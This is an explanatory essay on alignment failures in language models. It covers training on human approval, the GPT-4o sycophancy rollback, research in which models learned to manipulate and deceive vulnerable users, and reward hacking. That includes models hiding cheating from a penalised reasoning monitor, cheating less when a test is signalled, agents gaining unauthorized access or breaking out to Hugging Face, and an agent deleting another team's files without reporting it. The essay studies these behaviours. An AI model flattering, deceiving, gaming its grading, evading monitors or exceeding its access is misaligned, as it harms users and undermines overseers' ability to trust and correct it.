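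Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, raises another concern. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Barnett valued GPT-4's judgements partly because people could read them. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, its written judgement of a plan becomes weaker evidence about why it chose that plan.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports discouraging results. Partway through a model's development, researchers trained it on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The bad examples made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chats and agents. These results don't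 contradict Anthropic's, because the documents and the model were different, but together the two sets of results suggest that the benefit depends on details nobody has yet identified.

Researchers have had more success with failures they can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well. Unlike the conditions that the pump's owner kept adding, these fixes cover more than the exact cases that prompted them. But each fix addresses a problem that somebody had already noticed and built a test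 for.

Some failures outside fictional tests look more like the old stories. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The evaluators deliberately ran these models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and in the first three cases a setup mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic blames poor operational security, and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

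The pump threw a woman out of a building because its setting specified only distance. These models also gave too much weight to a narrow task, but they could have explained why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong. The pump was incapable of motivated reasoning, since only a system that understands an objection can find an argument for dismissing it. Better understanding therefore removes one cause of harmful shortcuts, but a system may still give an objection it understands too little weight when it acts.

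### Measuring what a model prefers

Training might give a language model something like a utility function, even though developers don't write one into it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests for this by asking models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checking whether a single utility function fits their answers. It finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

Coherence of this kind doesn't happen by chance. Ten outcomes can be paired in 45 ways, so there are $2^{45}$ possible sets of answers, and only $10!$ of them correspond to a ranking. A model that answered at random would produce a consistent ranking with probability

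$$\frac{10!}{2^{45}} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

The finding is therefore stronger than the observation that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. That observation lets us invent the outcomes after seeing the behaviour, but here the researchers fix the list first. They can also test whether a model's answers fit numerical values, not just a ranking. If the answers imply that one outcome is worth 10 and another 0, the model should treat an even chance of either as worth 5.

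Sceptics can reasonably reply that a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would be perfectly coherent, but we wouldn't say it valued long descriptions. Researchers can check for this by rewording the outcomes and changing their order, and a preference that survives deserves more attention. Sceptics can also reply that a model forced to choose may produce a ranking where it had none, like the person who must pick between the pyramids and the giant panda. Allowing the model to answer "neither" would help to distinguish such rankings from ones it already had.

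The harder problem is that these answers may not predict what a model does. People consistently say that exercise is important and then don't exercise. Sonnet 4 might consistently rank honesty above its own survival in a questionnaire and still blackmail Kyle when it has his emails and a goal to protect. Even if the answers did predict its choices, an agent can have a consistent ranking without searching the world for the highest-scoring outcome the way the pump does.

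If the measured preferences do influence behaviour, they create a different problem from the one in the wish stories. The pump's owner chose her goal but described it badly, whereas nobody chose the preferences that *Utility Engineering* tries to measure. A model with such preferences could interpret every request correctly and still weigh the consequences by standards its developers never considered. *Utility Engineering* therefore proposes changing the model's preferences as well as its behaviour. The model's developers would then have to decide which preferences to replace them with.

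## What happens when AI systems are trained on human approval

Developers use people's ratings to determine much of what a language model favours. People compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they picked. Of the widely used training methods, this one comes closest to building a machine that satisfies preferences, so its failures are evidence of how that goal works out in real systems.

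### From a rating to a reward

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the usual method in three steps. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually come from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

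$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Developers adjust the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer should score higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

During the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. Training then tries to maximize

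$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_0$ is the original, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The model that does best by this formula multiplies the original odds of flattery over frankness by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would now flatter people 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred frankness. Real training usually stops short of this point, but it moves in the same direction.

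The raters' choices don't show how much they care. Six raters might find the flattering answer slightly nicer while the other four consider the flattery a serious fault, and the gap would still be 0.41. The choices also don't show the raters' reasons. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters judged whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but all three judgements ended up in a single score.

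People can rate only what they see, so they may give a high rating to a response that didn't satisfy their preference. If a chatbot tells Alice that it has booked her flight when the booking has failed, she may give it a thumbs-up even though she has no ticket. Satisfying a preference also doesn't always do a person good. A man who is trying to stay sober may want a chatbot to tell him that one drink is fine.

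Paid raters judge answers to questions they didn't ask, often on subjects they don't know well. Kazeev and Phan argue that these raters rely on fluency, confidence and length. Training then rewards legal or medical answers that sound right to a layperson but that an expert might reject.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

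OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

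An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while signals that favour pleasing answers give the frank answer 1 and the flattering one 4. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the pleasing signals carry more than a quarter of the total weight. Three changes that each give those signals 10% of the weight would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

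OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, and their approval also influenced its decision to release the update. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reaction.

OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, so it had stated the goal correctly, and the mistake was in the training signals. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a likely cause, but it is not established that they contributed, or how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings.

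OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people soon regret following a chatbot's advice, as they might after quitting a job on impulse. But if a chatbot persuades someone that she was right in a quarrel, she may stay satisfied for years.

### Do people who like flattery lose by it?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with quarrels. They first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 language models thousands of accounts of personal situations and counting the answers that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

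The human rate in that last comparison was zero only because the researchers had picked posts where people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so almost any second judge would look lenient. Still, a model that sides with the writer in half of such cases is of little use to someone who wants to know whether to apologize.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants compared people who received flattering answers about a dispute with people who received non-flattering ones. The table gives the difference between the two groups.

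| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a dispute of their own | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects, so telling people that they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them.

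Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering answers. In a preprint with the same title that covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated these answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The difference in ratings is modest, but training on such ratings can still make a model flatter people habitually. The preprint suggests that the harm comes about because the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view.

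These experiments compare what people rate highly with what they intend to do immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone later lost a friend. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the Reddit community had already judged the participant's side to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in those disputes.

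Kazeev and Phan would grade such advice by whether the relationship recovers, not by whether the user liked it. That would expose flattery that people enjoy, but the developer would have to wait months and persuade users to report back, whereas it can collect a thumbs-up immediately and without effort.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The 11 models may flatter people for several reasons, including what they picked up from human writing. To isolate the effect of training on approval, researchers have to train a model that way and compare its behaviour before and after. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained the model on its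 best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
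| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Before this training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable in most of these situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Users of the booking model gave it good ratings because they wrongly believed they had tickets, so the ratings were high even though their preferences had not been satisfied. The therapy model did give users what they wanted at that moment, but it was not good for them.

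Real users wouldn't all reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sound advice. Suppose a user's approval is worth 1 and her disapproval −1. Sound advice for everybody then averages 0.96, and giving each user what she rewards averages 1, so training favors the second policy even though the difference is only 0.04.

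A few random checks could easily miss this behaviour. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with the 2% of users who are vulnerable.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the problem, because the harmful models scored no worse than the original model. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, the scores improved, but the therapy model remained about as harmful, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes led to subtler behaviour. The booking model, for example, stopped lying about tickets and instead discouraged users from travelling.

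When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it almost never decided against giving harmful advice. It usually argued that the advice would be good for the user. Nobody had trained it on written reasoning, so these excuses were a by-product of its training. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

The experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would, because the users were simulated. The smoking case is especially artificial, because the simulated users enjoyed themselves whenever they took the bad advice. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful, so the result isn't peculiar to one small model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on feedback from real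 people led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

The theory of influenceable preferences predicts that a system trained on approval will change people when doing so increases their approval. The model in the therapy experiment took the easier route of finding people who already gave approval readily.

### When a program does the grading

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of human raters by scoring results automatically, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. But an automatic score is also a proxy, so a system can get a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

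In a classic example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it went round in circles hitting them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, and the agent had no other information about what they wanted.

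Modern language models can usually explain what a task is for, but they still learn such tricks. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers began to encounter reward hacking as they used reinforcement learning to train models for complex tasks such as software development. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found some exploits by chance, were rewarded and repeated them. Models can therefore develop a habit of cheating without having planned to cheat.

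*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. It did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

As quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small, separate training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty meant to reduce shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its work. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused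 the drop in mentions.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from one company can differ a great deal. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

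A model that rarely cheats in tests may cheat more often elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, which is progress, but if signs of a test make it cheat less, tests will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

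In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The same article mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

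### Old stories and ordinary errors

The boat that circles in a lagoon is a clear example of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. So is the agent that frees up space by deleting a colleague's files, much as the outcome pump got the mother out of the building. GPT-4o's flattery is a looser example, since approval was only one of the things OpenAI trained it for.

The machines Bostrom imagines plan ahead and resist anyone who tries to stop them. GPT-4o flattered people because training had made flattering answers more likely, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was trying to raise its ratings. A model with such a habit has no reason to resist being replaced by an earlier version. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were more like Bostrom's machines, because they took several steps that nobody wanted to get the answers to one evaluation, but that is still very different from a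 lasting wish for high scores.

The GPT-4o update was also an ordinary engineering error in that OpenAI noticed it within days and undid it. This was easy because anyone could see the flattery by talking to the model, and the company still had the previous version. The underlying incentive remained, though, because people still prefer answers that take their side. The developers of the booking model would have had a harder time, since its users were content until they needed their tickets.

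Developers also can't tell from the known failures alone how many they have missed. Suppose they know of ten. They have probably missed about one if they catch 90% of failures, but about ninety if they catch 10%.

These cases are therefore hard to extrapolate to far more capable systems. A more capable model understands better what people want, so it is easier to train with examples of good conduct. Gray Swan's lowest cheating rates come from some of the most capable models available, so cheating evidently doesn't have to increase with ability. But greater ability also helps a model find loopholes, recognize tests and write answers with faults that a rater can't see.

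That last effect matters most for training on approval, because the method depends on people recognizing bad answers. A traveller with no ticket will find out at the airport and can change her rating. A patient who follows a persuasive but mistaken treatment plan may never learn that a better one existed, and his thumbs-up will go into the training data for the next model.
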